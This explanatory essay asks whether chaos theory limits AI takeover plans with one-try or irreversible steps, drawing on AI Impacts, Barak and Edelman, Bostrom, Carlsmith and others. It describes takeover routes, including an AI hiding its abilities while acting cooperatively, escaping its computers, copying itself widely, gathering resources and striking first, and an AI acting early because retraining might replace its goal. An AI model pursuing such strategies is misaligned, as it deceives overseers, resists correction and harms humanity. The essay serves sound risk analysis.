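# One-Shot and Irreversible Steps in AI Takeover Scenarios, and Whether They Bring Back the Chaos Objection

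## Chaos, feedback and steps that allow only one try

An AI takeover is a hypothetical event in which one AI system, or several acting together, gain control over humanity's future against people's will. Writers on AI risk have described many routes to a takeover, including seizing a government, escaping from the developer's computers and launching a surprise attack. On any of these routes, the AI would have to act with incomplete knowledge of the world, among people who would try to stop it. What a very intelligent machine could achieve would depend partly on how well it could foresee the results of its actions, and chaos theory, a branch of mathematics, sets limits on such foresight.

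### Sensitive dependence on initial conditions

A chaotic system follows exact rules, but its long-range behaviour can't be predicted because nobody ever knows its starting state exactly. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Chaos* (2008), such a system is deterministic, meaning that a given state can lead to only one future. It is also nonlinear, so its response is not proportional to the push it receives, and its behaviour never settles into a repeating pattern. Its best-known property is sensitive dependence on initial conditions, which means that two states that start out almost identical soon lead to very different ones. The gap between them grows exponentially, by the same factor in each equal stretch of time, until it is about as wide as the system allows. The Lyapunov exponent measures the rate of this growth.

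In *You Can't Predict a Game of Pinball*, Heninger (2023) uses only school geometry to analyze a ball bouncing among three disks. The disks form a triangle near the top of a pinball table. Each has a radius R of 2 cm, and the distance L between disks is 5 cm. Heninger leaves out friction, the slope of the table and powered bumpers, so the ball reflects off whatever it hits.

Suppose the aim is off by a tiny distance. Because the disk is curved, the ball meets its surface at a slightly different angle, and the reflection doubles that difference. The actual path then diverges from the intended one, and by the time the ball reaches the next disk, the error has grown by a factor of at least 2L/R, which is five for these sizes. The next bounce multiplies it by five again. After 12 bounces, an error of 10<sup>-10</sup> m, about the width of an atom, has grown by a factor of 5<sup>12</sup>, or roughly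 244 million, to 2.4 cm. That is more than the radius of a disk, so a ball that should have struck a disk in the centre may miss it.

More thinking does not help with this. Nobody can place a ball more precisely than the width of an atom, and under Heisenberg's uncertainty principle, fixing its position more tightly would make its velocity less certain. Better equipment helps, but slowly. By the same arithmetic, a launcher accurate to a tenth of a millimetre allows useful predictions for about three bounces, and making it a million times more accurate adds fewer than nine more.

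Weather is the classic natural example of chaos. Heninger and Johnson (2023), in *Superintelligence Is Not Omniscience*, say that detailed forecasts are useful for about ten days, after which a guess based on the local historical climate does better. The time at which a forecast becomes no better than the long-run average is called the system's prediction horizon. Lab Manager's *Predictability Limit* reports similar figures from researchers at Penn State: reliable daily forecasts reach nine or ten days in the mid-latitudes, new technology could add four or five more, and the limit in principle is about two weeks. According to Selz and Craig (2026), in *Can AI‐Based Weather Prediction Models Simulate the Butterfly Effect?*, tiny disturbances grow fastest in storm clouds and scramble the cloud pattern within 6 to 12 hours, then spread outwards and change the largest movements of the atmosphere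 after about two weeks.

Researchers still dispute the two-week figure. Vonich and Hakim (2025), in *Atmospheric Predictability Beyond 30 Days with Machine Learning*, searched for the starting conditions from which GraphCast, a machine-learning weather model, would best reproduce the weather of 2020. The conditions they found cut the error at ten days by 86% on average, and some skill lasted beyond 30 days. But the search used the weather that the forecast was supposed to predict, and Vonich and Hakim leave open whether anyone could find such conditions in real time. In a second model, the same starting conditions brought a gain of at most 21%, so part of the improvement probably came from cancelling GraphCast's own errors. Another reason for caution is that none of the several AI weather models that Selz and Craig tested, including GraphCast, reproduced the growth of tiny disturbances in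 a physically consistent way. The horizon may turn out to be longer than two weeks, but the argument about AI requires only that it is finite and gets harder and harder to extend.

### The chaos-based objection

Heninger and Johnson apply all this to superintelligence, by which they mean a mind of arbitrarily high ability that still obeys the laws of physics. The chaos-based objection starts from the premise that a long plan is only as good as the planner's predictions of what each action will lead to. In the world's many chaotic systems, small errors of knowledge soon make predictions useless. A more intelligent planner can begin with smaller errors, but this lets it predict only a little further ahead. On this argument, the returns to intelligence diminish, and a superhuman AI would have little advantage over humans in long-range planning, however far ahead it was in other things.

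In *AI Safety Arguments Affected by Chaos* (2023), AI Impacts, a group that studies the future of AI, applies the objection to a particular kind of takeover story. An AI confined to a box makes a remark that slightly alters its guard's tone of voice in the next conversation. This starts a chain of events that no human could follow and that ends with factories able to kill everyone. AI Impacts replies that "no intelligence in the world" could make the predictions this plan requires, because some part of the chain will involve a chaotic system. It also compares three games. Most people already play tic-tac-toe perfectly, so a superintelligence could do no better. Chess left plenty of room to improve on the best humans, and machines have outplayed them since 1997. In pinball, neither a human nor a machine can plan a shot through more than a few bounces. For anyone who accepts the objection,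 much of what matters in a takeover is closer to pinball than to chess.

Proponents of the chaos objection qualify it. Heninger and Johnson accept that a chaotic system's statistics are often predictable even when its particular course is not, though in some systems the statistics also drift unpredictably. It is also unclear how much of human affairs is strictly chaotic. AI Impacts thinks markets are probably somewhat chaotic and reports chaos in single neurons and small networks of neurons, but chaos is hard to distinguish from noise in recordings of the whole brain. Applying conclusions about pinball to politics is therefore partly an argument by analogy. AI Impacts also does not believe that chaos makes humans safe. Boaz Barak and Ben Edelman had concluded from a related argument that people aided by narrower AI tools could compete with a superintelligence, but AI Impacts thinks this is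 unlikely.

### The feedback reply

The usual answer to the objection also comes from pinball, and Heninger describes the relevant facts himself. Professional players catch the ball on the flippers, the two small bats at the bottom of the table, and then send it up a ramp that scores well and returns it to the flippers. They don't try to predict its path among the disks. The writer Gwern, whom a reviewer quotes in the discussion of *You Can't Predict a Game of Pinball* on the forum LessWrong, says that professionals can play for days without losing a ball and stop mainly because of fatigue. Heninger takes this as evidence that people do best by avoiding chaos, while his critics think it refutes the objection because the limit on prediction does not visibly limit the score.

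The feedback reply is that an agent that can observe results and correct its course needs to predict only as far as its next correction, not all the way to a distant goal. A LessWrong commenter on *Superintelligence is not omniscience* gives the example of an expert player who keeps the ball where the next action can still control it. The commenter describes intelligence as more a matter of pushing events in an intended direction than of forecasting them.

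The arithmetic of the three disks shows why feedback works. Suppose someone can see the ball's position to within a millimetre and reach into the machine to move it. By the next bounce, the error has grown to about five millimetres. The person looks again, which reduces the error to one millimetre, and moves the ball to where it should be. Vision accurate to a millimetre is enough for a thousand bounces, provided the person can move the ball by several millimetres each time. Without these corrections, a launch accurate to the width of an atom fails after twelve bounces.

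The longest comment on the pinball essay adds an example from engineering. The hot plasma in a fusion reactor is extremely chaotic and would disperse within milliseconds if left alone, yet fast and not especially sophisticated control systems hold it in place. The commenter generalises that speed of control, quality of prediction and power of intervention can substitute for one another. An agent that reacts very quickly can manage with poor forecasts and weak pushes. Sensitive dependence can even help it, because a small push at the right moment has a large effect.

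A separate post, *Chaos alone is no bar to superintelligence*, argues that if chaos ruled out successful long-range planning, humans couldn't do it either, and they plainly can. This is a good answer to the claim that chaos makes planning impossible. It is weaker against the more careful claim that returns diminish, because humans might already have found most of the regularities worth finding. The post acknowledges that whether they have is the key question, and replies that nobody has given a good reason to think so.

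The two sides disagree less than the tone of their exchange suggests. AI Impacts grants that humans "might still be controllable" even if nobody can predict them, and notes that anyone who wanted to control the weather would have to adjust their inputs every day. One LessWrong participant agrees that chaotic systems can be steered, but "only with ongoing intervention". Once the controller loses contact, the system stops doing what the controller wanted. According to another comment in the same discussion, opponents who observe and correct faster can cancel a small push before it grows, and can make themselves harder to predict by randomizing their decisions.

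### Open and closed loop

Control engineers distinguish between closed-loop and open-loop control. In a closed loop, the controller measures the result and adjusts what it does next, as a thermostat does when it switches the heating off in a warm room. In an open loop, the controller carries out a fixed plan whatever happens, as a timer does when it runs a boiler for an hour every morning, even on hot days. Open-loop control is simpler and cheaper, and it is often good enough when people know the process well. Antsaklis (2011), in *Fundamental Characteristics of Feedback Mechanisms*, gives uncertainty about the process as a reason to use feedback instead. A controller with complete information about the room, the boiler and the weather could heat the room correctly without measuring its temperature.

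Most real activity mixes the two. A pinball player controls the ball while it rests on a flipper, but once it leaves, the player cannot touch it until it comes back down. An uncorrected window is a period in which an agent cannot observe results or cannot act on them. The ball's time out of reach is an uncorrected window even if the player sees it heading for the gap between the flippers, because the player cannot change its course.

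If a plan includes a window in which errors can't be corrected, it requires some prediction, at least across that window. How much depends on how fast errors grow during the window and on the margin, which is how far the outcome can stray from the plan before the step fails. Good pinball players need little prediction because they use the ramp, which is a short and regular route, unlike the space between the disks, and because the ball only has to return within reach of a flipper. The feedback reply is convincing for plans made up of steps like this. It is less convincing where the window is long or the margin is narrow, and where a mistake can't be corrected afterwards.

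### Correction, second tries and undoing

People often call a risky act "one-shot" or say there is no going back. These phrases conflate three properties that can occur separately.

The lack of correction during a step is the same uncorrected window discussed earlier. After throwing a dart, the player can't change where it lands, but in practice the player can pull it out of the board and throw it again.

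A one-try step is one whose failure ends the plan or removes the chance to try again. Running for the last train of the night is an example. The runner can adjust along the way by checking the time, speeding up or cutting across the car park, but there is no later train to catch. A runner who does catch the train can easily undo the step by getting off at the next station.

An irreversible step has effects that nobody can undo, whether or not the step succeeds. A carpenter sawing a board can adjust the saw to follow the line, and can fetch another board if the cut goes wrong, but can't put the sawn board back together.

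Some acts have all of these properties. A diamond cutter who splits a rough stone with a single blow cannot adjust the blow once it has begun, try again on the same stone, or rejoin the pieces.

| Act | Correction during the act | Another try after failure | Effects reversible |
|---|---|---|---|
| Throwing a dart in practice | No | Yes | Yes |
| Running for the last train | Yes | No | Yes |
| Sawing a board, with others in stock | Yes | Yes | No |
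| Splitting a diamond with one blow | No | No | No |

Whether a step allows only one try depends on the circumstances as well as the act. If the carpenter has only one board left, sawing it becomes a one-try step. A failure can remove the next chance by using up something the agent cannot replace, as with the diamond, or by alerting other people, who then take precautions. A burglar who sets off an alarm still has the tools and skill to try again, but the house may now be guarded.

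The properties also differ in what they require of a planner. An agent needs to predict when it cannot make corrections along the way, though repeated attempts can partly make up for this. A beginner at darts cannot steer a dart in flight but can see where it landed and aim the next one differently. Without a second try, the agent cannot learn this way either, and must know everything it needs before it acts. If it has only one try but can make corrections throughout, as the runner can, it has to avoid a fatal mistake but does not need a forecast made an hour earlier. Irreversibility does not change how far ahead an agent must predict to succeed. It makes mistakes more serious, but it can also help the agent, because a success that nobody can reverse needs no further defence.

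Takeover attempts may have any of these properties. Plotters whose coup fails may be in prison the next day, and an attacker whose first strike leaves the enemy able to respond may not get a second. The feedback reply depends on the AI being able to observe the result of a step and correct for it, and steps like these may allow neither. If a takeover includes a one-try step, must the AI predict far ahead after all, and does chaos then limit it?

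## The case that one-try steps bring the chaos limit back

One could argue that an AI takeover would include steps the AI can't correct, and that these steps bring the chaos limit back. During such a step, the AI is like someone launching a ball among the pinball disks, and greater intelligence gives it only a little more foresight. Nobody seems to have set out this argument in full, but its parts exist, mostly in essays and forum discussions. The best place to start is an essay by the computer scientists Boaz Barak and Ben Edelman on why intelligence may matter less in strategy than in engineering.

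### Short-term and long-term goals

*AI will change the world, but won't take it over* (Barak and Edelman, 2022) sorts goals by how soon anyone can judge the result. A goal is short-term if the finished work can stand on its own merits, like software or a bridge design. It is long-term if nobody can assess the strategy with confidence until someone has tried it, as is usual for heads of government and chief executives. Taking over the world is a long-term goal in this sense. A footnote lists what planning for it might involve: setting up many companies to earn large sums, winning political campaigns in several countries, and secretly building laboratories.

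Barak and Edelman claim that processing more information helps less the further ahead one tries to predict. They draw on weather forecasting, where a large simulation easily beats a rule of thumb for tomorrow but not beyond the prediction horizon. They expect the same pattern wherever many people react to one another, because each person is hard to predict. They claim only that society shares the sensitivity of chaotic systems to small differences, not that it meets the full mathematical definition of chaos.

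Barak and Edelman also think a superintelligent AI would compete against people helped by short-term AI, rather than people as they are today, as takeover stories usually assume. Short-term AI systems write code, find security holes or run simulations but pursue no strategy of their own. Barak and Edelman imagine two firms, one with a human CEO and AI engineers and advisers, the other with AI in every role. Both have superhuman engineering, so the all-AI firm pulls ahead only if its CEO is a much better strategist, and strategy is where they expect AI's advantage to be smallest. They conclude that powerful AIs with long-term goals could take over only if they also outclassed, in several important fields, anything people could do with short-term AI.

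This argument does not assume that AI is weak. Barak and Edelman expect AI to surpass humans in software engineering, hacking and marketing, and they accept for the sake of argument that someone will build an AI that can plan over years.

### The Swedish test scores

Barak and Edelman use Swedish data as evidence that leadership rewards intelligence less than other work does. The Swedish army tested young men at entry, and Barak and Edelman take average scores and earnings for men in elite occupations from a paper by Dal Bó and colleagues.

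| Occupation | Average score | Standard deviations above the mean | Annual earnings (thousand kronor) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Doctors | 7.4 | 1.2 | 640 |
| Economists | 7.0 | 1.0 | 530 |
| Lawyers and judges | 6.8 | 0.9 | 568 |
| Political scientists | 6.8 | 0.9 | 513 |
| CEOs, 250 or more employees | 6.7 | 0.85 | 1,926 |
| Members of parliament | 6.4 | 0.7 | 802 |
| Mayors | 6.2 | 0.6 | 679 |
| CEOs, 25–249 employees | 6.2 | 0.6 | 1,046 |
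| CEOs, 10–24 employees | 5.8 | 0.4 | 675 |

Barak and Edelman argue that if fast information processing were the key to running a company or a country, leaders would come from the top 0.1% of test scorers, about three standard deviations above the mean. The CEOs of Sweden's largest firms average less than one standard deviation above it. Doctors score higher than these CEOs but earn a third as much. Barak and Edelman doubt that companies would keep choosing the wrong CEOs when the pay is so high.

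The scores can be read another way. AI Impacts suggests that CEOs may need charisma as well, and that boards give up some intelligence to get it. A reader commenting on the LessWrong version of the essay, *AI will change the world, but won’t take it over*, makes a similar point, that selecting for a second trait lowers the average of the first, even if more of the first would help at every level. Suppose that large companies hire the most suitable one man in a thousand, suitability and test scores both follow a bell curve, and the correlation between them is only 0.25. The men hired will then average about 0.84 standard deviations above the mean on the test, almost exactly the Swedish figure, even though a higher score makes a man more suitable on average all the way up the scale.

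In the same table, however, the average score among CEOs rises with the size of the company, from 5.8 to 6.7, so the men who run the most complicated firms also tend to be the cleverest. Whatever the scores imply about long-range strategy, they come from jobs with plenty of feedback. A CEO, for example, sees sales figures every month and can change course, while a one-try step may provide no feedback at all.

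### Predicting a chain of human reactions

Heninger and Johnson, who wrote AI Impacts' page on chaos and AI safety, make a stronger claim about a narrower case. They argue that no intelligence could carry out a plan that rests on a long chain of predicted human reactions, like the one that begins with a guard's tone of voice. They admit in a footnote that they have heard this story only in conversation and never found it in writing. They also say that it isn't the main reason many people worry about AI, so refuting it would change few minds.

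The rest of their page covers AI safety arguments that chaos might weaken. They think it most affects two of them. One is the argument that intelligence can go far beyond the human level. The other concerns whole brain emulation, or running a copy of a person's brain on a computer. An AI with such a copy could try thousands of messages on it and send the real person whichever worked best. But where neurons behave chaotically, a small error typically grows almost threefold in less than a second, so the copy and the person would soon diverge. The same difficulty would weaken an AI's threat to torture simulated copies of its guard and make it harder to design an image or text that hijacks a particular brain.

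Without a working copy, the AI would have to rely on rules of thumb about how people tend to behave. Humans do this too, but they can also imagine being in someone else's place with a brain of the same design. AI Impacts accepts that much human behaviour is still predictable, either because the relevant parts of the brain are not chaotic or because their statistics are stable. It proposes checking how far manipulation can go by studying the most effective brainwashing that humans have managed, but it has not done this.

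Heninger and Johnson nevertheless think that Barak and Edelman overstate their conclusion. Finding good rules of thumb for a chaotic system is hard, and skill helps, so the best possible strategy is still hard to find when the horizon is distant. But each further increase in intelligence brings a smaller benefit. People are also bad at many things that are not inherently unpredictable. On their account, the gap between a superintelligence and humans with AI tools may be smaller than one would expect, but nobody has shown that it is close to zero.

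### The argument premise by premise

With a few additions from other writers, these pieces make an argument about one-try steps:

1. A takeover contains at least one step that the AI can't attempt twice.
2. The success of that step depends on the reactions of many people.
3. Nobody, however intelligent, can predict those reactions in detail.
4. The AI can't observe the reactions and correct for them during the step.
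5. At that step, therefore, the AI is under the same ceiling as human plotters.

**A step without a second try.** In *On “first critical tries” in AI alignment*, the philosopher Joe Carlsmith discusses decisive strategic advantages. An AI has one on its own if it could take over without help from other AIs. A set of AIs has one jointly if they are able to coordinate and would succeed by doing so. The "first critical try" normally belongs to humans, who need the AI not to use such an advantage the first time it has one. But the AI also faces a test. It would succeed by definition if it had the advantage, but it may wrongly believe it does, and acting on that mistake would reveal it.

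An AI may have reason to take its one try before it knows enough to be sure of success. According to *Can the AI afford to wait*, further training might replace the AI's goal, so the AI may never get a later chance to pursue its present one. *Will an overconfident AGI mistakenly expect to conquer the world* (2023) adds that an AGI (artificial general intelligence, roughly an AI with abilities as broad as a human's) might act early because other AGIs with different values could move first.

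The case assumes that a takeover requires steps that depend on the behaviour of many people. Chaos theory has no bearing on whether this is true. The companies, campaigns and hidden laboratories in Barak and Edelman's footnote all need employees, voters or suppliers to behave in certain ways, and a coup depends on whether soldiers and officials obey. The assumption is less secure for an escape, since copying files out of a data centre may depend mainly on software and a handful of people.

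**Reactions that nobody can predict.** This argument draws on Heninger and Johnson, but other writers reach a similar premise without chaos. *Will an overconfident AGI mistakenly expect to conquer the world* predicts that an AGI will be well calibrated on questions that are easy to test, meaning its 80% predictions come true about 80% of the time. It finds no reason to expect this of an early AGI's predictions about new kinds of interaction with humans. Barak and Edelman note that a program learning chess can return to an earlier position and try a different move, which nobody can do in the real world. If each step also carries some risk of a dead end, the chance of learning anything from the final result falls exponentially with the number of steps. AI developers have made progress since 2022 in training systems from final results, but they still can't return to an earlier stage of a real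 coup and try again.

These considerations are about lack of practice, which is a different limit from chaos. More data or better simulations can reduce an AI's ignorance, but they can't stop small errors from growing. The conclusion that even a superintelligence would hit the ceiling depends on the chaos limit, for which the evidence is thinner, mostly findings about neurons and an analogy with weather.

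According to the feedback reply, control can substitute for foresight. A commenter on Heninger's pinball essay cites an economics paper by Millner and Heyen on this trade-off. Under the one-try argument, the same trade-off means that an agent that cannot correct course during a step needs more foresight beforehand.

One participant in the forum exchange on steering chaotic systems disputes this, arguing that someone who knows such a system's workings and present state well enough can steer it into a chosen future with an arbitrarily weak push. No realistic planner knows that much. Another commenter pointed out that opponents with faster feedback could cancel the push with far less intelligence than it took to design.

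The defenders' speed matters more here than their cleverness. Suppose a disturbance grows fivefold at each stage, as in the pinball example, and the defenders remove 90% of it after every stage. The disturbance then halves each time, and after ten stages it is about a thousandth of its original size. The defenders don't need to know who caused it or why. But if they check only after every second stage, it grows 25-fold between checks, and removing 90% leaves it two and a half times as large as it was after the previous check, so it keeps growing despite their corrections.

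In the same discussion of Heninger and Johnson's post, the commenter who defends this view names two exceptions. The push might reliably disable the defenders, or it might plant something in the system that repairs itself and keeps steering towards the original aim. Both exceptions matter a great deal for takeover, because a first strike is an attempt to disable the defenders, and an AI that copies itself onto other people's computers has planted something that can go on steering. The premise therefore holds well for a subtle nudge but much less well for an act meant to stop the other side from responding.

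Barak and Edelman come closest to concluding that humans and AI face the same ceiling on prediction, and Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor take a similar view of forecasting. Kaj Sotala, in a paper on how far AI could exceed human ability, also finds real limits to prediction but thinks AI could still improve on humans substantially. Both can be true, because AI could get closer to a shared ceiling than humans do.

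A small difference in foresight may also be enough to decide whether a one-try step succeeds. Making the pinball launcher a million times more accurate gains only a few more bounces. But if the step lasts six bounces, the more accurate launcher succeeds, while the ordinary one fails after about three. A critic of Barak and Edelman makes the same point about war, arguing that forecasting the weather one day further ahead than the enemy could have a major effect on strategy.

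### Where the argument and its sources diverge

The pseudonymous writer titotal comes closest to stating this case in full, in the discussion of *The first AGI will be a buggy mess*. In what seems to titotal the most plausible route to takeover, an AI gains wealth and power through a company or small country that believes it is in charge, then uses the research staff to develop a weapon that nobody can resist. But titotal argues that even this plan would fail for an early AGI, because it has many steps and involves many unpredictable people. The AI would have no training data for running a secret worldwide conspiracy, so it would have to gamble at some points, and it would lose if people discovered the plot before it was ready.

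Titotal's argument shares nearly every premise with this case but attributes the AI's difficulty to a lack of practice. Titotal compares takeover to self-driving cars, which need long experience of rare events on real roads, and contrasts both with Go, which a program can master by playing against itself. Titotal also limits the conclusion to early systems, expecting that an AI might attempt a takeover at a level of ability far below what success requires, so failed attempts would come first and put people on their guard. Another participant objects that a capable AI would know its own weaknesses and avoid plans that relied on things it did badly. Titotal replies that any takeover plan will include some steps of that kind.

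Barak and Edelman's essay, *AI will change the world, but won’t take it over*, also differs from the one-try argument because its ceiling comes from the length of the horizon, while a one-try step may be short. A coup can be over in a day, and a break-in to a computer network in minutes. Barak and Edelman say that AI's greatest advantages lie in short tasks with clear results, and they count hacking among the skills at which it will surpass people. One reader of the essay concluded that an AI with no edge in long-range planning would choose a simple, short plan that used its strengths, such as breaking into as many computers as possible. For the ceiling to apply to a step like this, errors would have to grow large within hours or minutes. That is conceivable for a frightened crowd or a confused chain of command, but it is hard to see why it would be true of software.

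### Kosoy's objection about growth

Vanessa Kosoy, who works on the mathematical theory of AI alignment, thinks Barak and Edelman misapply chaos theory. Kosoy's objection starts with chaotic systems whose possible states are bounded, like the positions of a ball on a pinball table. After enough bounces, the chance of finding the ball in any given part of the table no longer depends on where it started. Mathematicians call this settled pattern of chances a stationary distribution. Once a system reaches it, no information about the starting state remains.

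Kosoy argues that resources and technology are not bounded in this way on any scale that matters. Economic output and technical knowledge have grown for long periods without settling into a fixed pattern. Physical limits must eventually stop this growth, but humanity is nowhere near them. Information about the starting conditions can therefore survive. If two sisters earn the same salary, and one saves a tenth of it for thirty years while the other saves nothing, the saver will almost certainly end up richer, even though nobody can forecast the stock market for a single day of that period. An AI that accumulated money and technology could gain from long-range planning in the same way.

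Barak replied that the future combines a changing component, whose trend a fairly simple rule captures well, with a chaotic component that amounts to noise in the long run. Complicated rules are more sensitive to noise, and Barak pointed to theorems to this effect about Boolean functions, which turn a list of yes-or-no inputs into a yes or a no. Over long periods, then, most of the achievable accuracy comes from the simple component. On this view, both humans and AI can foresee growth, and the AI gets no special advantage from doing so.

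Kosoy found this suspect without a more rigorous statement and offered another picture, in which processes run at many speeds at once and the state where a fast process settles acts as a control on a slower one. A planner can start from the slow change it wants and work back to what it should do now. For example, a forester who wants an oak wood in a hundred years needs to keep deer out until the saplings are tall, but doesn't need to forecast the weather on any given day.

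Neither Barak nor Kosoy proved their case. Barak's reply shows how a simple forecast could be as good as a complicated one, but a planner also has to find the action that changes the trend, which may take a lot of intelligence even if the trend is easy to see. Kosoy's picture fits the run-up to a one-try step better than the step itself. An AI gathering resources can correct its mistakes as it goes, just as the forester can mend the fence every spring, but it may not have that chance when it finally acts. The resources can give it a wider margin for error, however. An AI with enough money, machines and allies might succeed however any particular official reacted, in which case the unpredictability of officials would no longer protect anyone.

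### Would the argument rule out human planning?

The chaos-based objection has been criticized for proving too much, since it would also rule out human planning. The same criticism applies to this argument, which would imply that no coup, surprise attack or prison break had ever worked. Some have worked, so the premises can't all be true in a form strong enough to make success impossible. The likely fault is in the inference from unpredictable details to an unpredictable result. A coup can succeed if its leaders are right that enough soldiers will stay in their barracks, even if they don't know what each soldier will do.

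A defender of the argument can instead claim that an AI would succeed about as often as human plotters do, which is about as often as luck, preparation and margin for error allow. This version avoids the charge that the argument makes planning impossible. But it requires humans to be already close to the best possible at choosing a moment, judging allies and keeping secrets. Nobody has shown this, and any proof would also have to leave room for the progress that people are likely to make. A plan with several one-try steps would be less likely to succeed, since the odds multiply, but this is equally true for humans.

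The comparison also assumes that the planner can't make the system less chaotic. AI Impacts warns that people can sometimes engineer the chaos out of a system or make it irrelevant, and predicts that any intelligent planner will tend to reduce chaos because plans are easier to make without it. Some systems can be controlled this way without feedback. A double pendulum, one rod swinging from the end of another, moves chaotically when it swings freely, but shaking its pivot fast enough can hold it upright. Whether a planner could do something similar to an army or a government before the decisive day depends on how armies and governments work.

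The burden of proof is also uneven. A reader of Barak and Edelman's blog post remarked that an AI needs to find only one strategy that gives it a significant advantage over humans, while anyone who says it can't must rule out all of them. The chaos limit would return in full only if every workable route to takeover included a one-try step with a narrow margin and uncertainty that couldn't be removed beforehand. The comparative version is easier to support, but it offers less assurance of safety because human plotters with no special foresight have taken over governments.

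## The case that decisive steps need little foresight

A planner can usually influence what its decisive step looks like, whereas the argument from one-try steps assumes that the AI has to take the step as it finds it. The planner can do the slow, uncertain work beforehand, while it can still correct mistakes, and leave only a short action with a wide margin for error. Small errors then have little time to grow, and the margin absorbs the ones that do. If an AI could arrange its plan this way, chaos would hardly affect the decisive step.

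### A long preparation and a short strike

The philosopher Nick Bostrom describes a plan like this in *Superintelligence* (2014), as part of a four-phase takeover sequence. In the first phase, researchers build an AI that depends on them to improve it. In the second, the AI becomes better than they are at improving it and makes itself far more intelligent than any human. In the third, covert preparation, it forms a long-term plan and hides its abilities. It behaves cooperatively, gets out of its computer if its makers have isolated it, obtains money, and finds people or machines to act for it in the physical world. The last phase, overt implementation, begins when the AI is strong enough not to need secrecy. It may begin by attacking humans and any automated systems that could resist.

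Preparation can take a long time, but the AI sees results throughout and can adjust. If it loses one source of money, it can look for another. Only the strike has to work on the first try, and Bostrom also describes a scenario without a strike. An AI that is certain nobody can interfere may start building on a huge scale, and the construction kills people by destroying their habitat.

The preparation also carries a one-try risk, since anyone who discovered it might be able to end the whole plan. Bostrom expects an AI to keep secrets better than human conspirators do. Its parts need not have interests of their own, so it would have no disgruntled employees for a rival to bribe. But it might not have long to prepare before a rival catches up. Bostrom puts the runner-up between one month and five years behind the leader in six technology races between the great powers, including those for the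 atomic bomb and the first satellite.

Bostrom also assumes some of what his sequence would need to show. He stipulates that the AI doesn't adopt a plan that present-day humans could see was bound to fail, but this doesn't establish that a good plan exists. The computer scientist Ernest Davis, quoted in the reading-group guide *Superintelligence 8*, doubts that a large gain in intelligence must bring a large gain in power. Bostrom compares a superintelligence and a human to a human and a mouse. Davis asks whether an elephant and a mouse might be the better comparison, since an elephant has a far larger brain than a mouse but doesn't control what mice do.

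### Simple plans for a planner that can't see far

Barak and Edelman expected AI to have little advantage in long-range strategy. One reader replied that AI would therefore choose a short, simple plan, and sketched an example. The AI would first spread to as many computers as it could, which the reader marked as the point of no return. It would then develop new technology, learn to handle people somewhat better than the average person does, and recruit helpers. The irreversible step in this plan comes early and relies on hacking, where Barak and Edelman expect AI to surpass humans. The later stages require more knowledge of people, but by then the AI could make several attempts.

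Another reader argued that the difficulty of prediction gives an AI a reason to gather power. An AI that knows it can't foresee the future has little reason to commit to a particular takeover plan. It does better to collect money, computing power and influence, which are useful for almost any goal and arouse little suspicion. The reader thought that an AI with enough of these might be able to disempower humanity even if it were worse than people at long-range planning.

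One of the two essayists asked in reply why an AI would manage this more easily than an ambitious human helped by short-term AI. If a human could do it too, the essayist said, the measures that restrain powerful people might also restrain the AI, as long as it wasn't much more capable than its human-run opponents. Whether that condition holds depends on relative strength and has little to do with chaos. An AI with the same foresight as its opponents could still have more computers, better engineers or more allies.

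### Predicting the winner without the moves

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute make a more general claim in their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025). According to AI Frontiers' *Summary of “If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies”* (2025), they acknowledge that much about AI is hard to forecast but think it is easy to see that people would lose control of a superhuman AI. On the book's website, in *Isn’t it impossible to predict the behavior of a superintelligence?*, they compare this to playing chess against the program Stockfish. A human would have to be as good at chess as Stockfish to predict its moves, but can easily predict that it will win.

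Chess players make such predictions with Elo ratings, numbers that summarize a player's past results. If one player's rating is D points below the other's, the weaker player's expected score is 1/(1 + 10<sup>D/400</sup>), where a win counts as one and a draw as a half. The formula uses no information about the moves. In *When do "brains beat brawn" in Chess?*, the blogger titotal, who is rated about 1100, estimates a 1 in 500 chance of beating a master rated 2200 and a 1 in 24,000 chance of beating Magnus Carlsen, the world's top player, who is rated 2853. titotal adds that such estimates are crude when the rating gap is very large.

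The comparison works for chess because ratings rest on thousands of games under the same rules. Nobody has a record like this for contests between an AI and humanity. Chess also gives the stronger player constant feedback, since Stockfish chooses each move after its opponent has replied to the last one. If it had to fix forty moves before the game began, an unexpected reply would soon make one of them illegal or disastrous. Its superiority is therefore evidence about contests with feedback, and it carries over to a one-shot step only if the AI can keep observing and responding during the step or has made its opponent's replies unimportant.

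A commenter on the LessWrong version of *When do "brains beat brawn" in Chess?* argues that in a chaotic world, an intelligence advantage shows only on average over a long time, whereas a struggle for world domination might be a single contest. Someone much cleverer than a meteorologist, for example, would hardly do better at a single forecast of the weather a year ahead. But the commenter adds that controlling the planet's weather might take fewer resources than predicting it that far ahead. The same could be true of a takeover, since an AI does not need to forecast an outcome it can force.

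Chess also shows the limits of an advantage in skill. *To what extent can humans forecast the impacts of superintelligent AGI?* discusses AlphaZero, which has an estimated rating of 3500. It lost 24 of 1,200 games against Stockfish, so even a dominant player has some chance of losing a single decisive game. The post values a pawn at about 200 rating points. Without its queen, AlphaZero would then play at about 1500, and a grandmaster rated 2500 should beat it almost every time. Predicting the winner therefore requires considering both skill and resources, and an AI that began with far fewer resources than humanity would have a larger handicap than a missing queen.

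The winner also doesn't need to see furthest ahead. In the discussion of *Stockfish is not a chess superintelligence (and it doesn’t need to be)*, a commenter mentions chess puzzles a couple of hundred moves deep in which every move is forced. People can find the solution, but programs fail to find it among the possible branches. Stockfish still beats people because such positions rarely come up.

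### Four ways to need less foresight

A planner has at least four ways to reduce how much prediction a one-try step requires. It can wait for a favourable moment, build a large margin, use fast feedback during the step, or choose actions that work whatever the opponent does.

Suppose a sailor wants to cross a strait in a small boat, and only one day in twenty is calm enough. If the sailor has to choose the date three months ahead, no forecast will help, and the chance of good weather is 5%. A sailor who waits in the harbour and checks the sky each morning will leave after about three weeks on average, and needs a forecast for only the next few hours instead of one three months ahead. Waiting works only if good days keep coming and the sailor can recognise them. Meanwhile, supplies run down and someone else may cross first.

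Extra resources help in a different way, by making up for individual failures. A general who must get a message through enemy territory might think each messenger has an even chance of arriving. If seven messengers set out by separate routes, the chance that none arrives is 1 in 128. The general still can't predict what will happen to any of them, but the message will almost certainly get through. The amount of extra resources needed depends partly on how long the step lasts and how fast errors grow.

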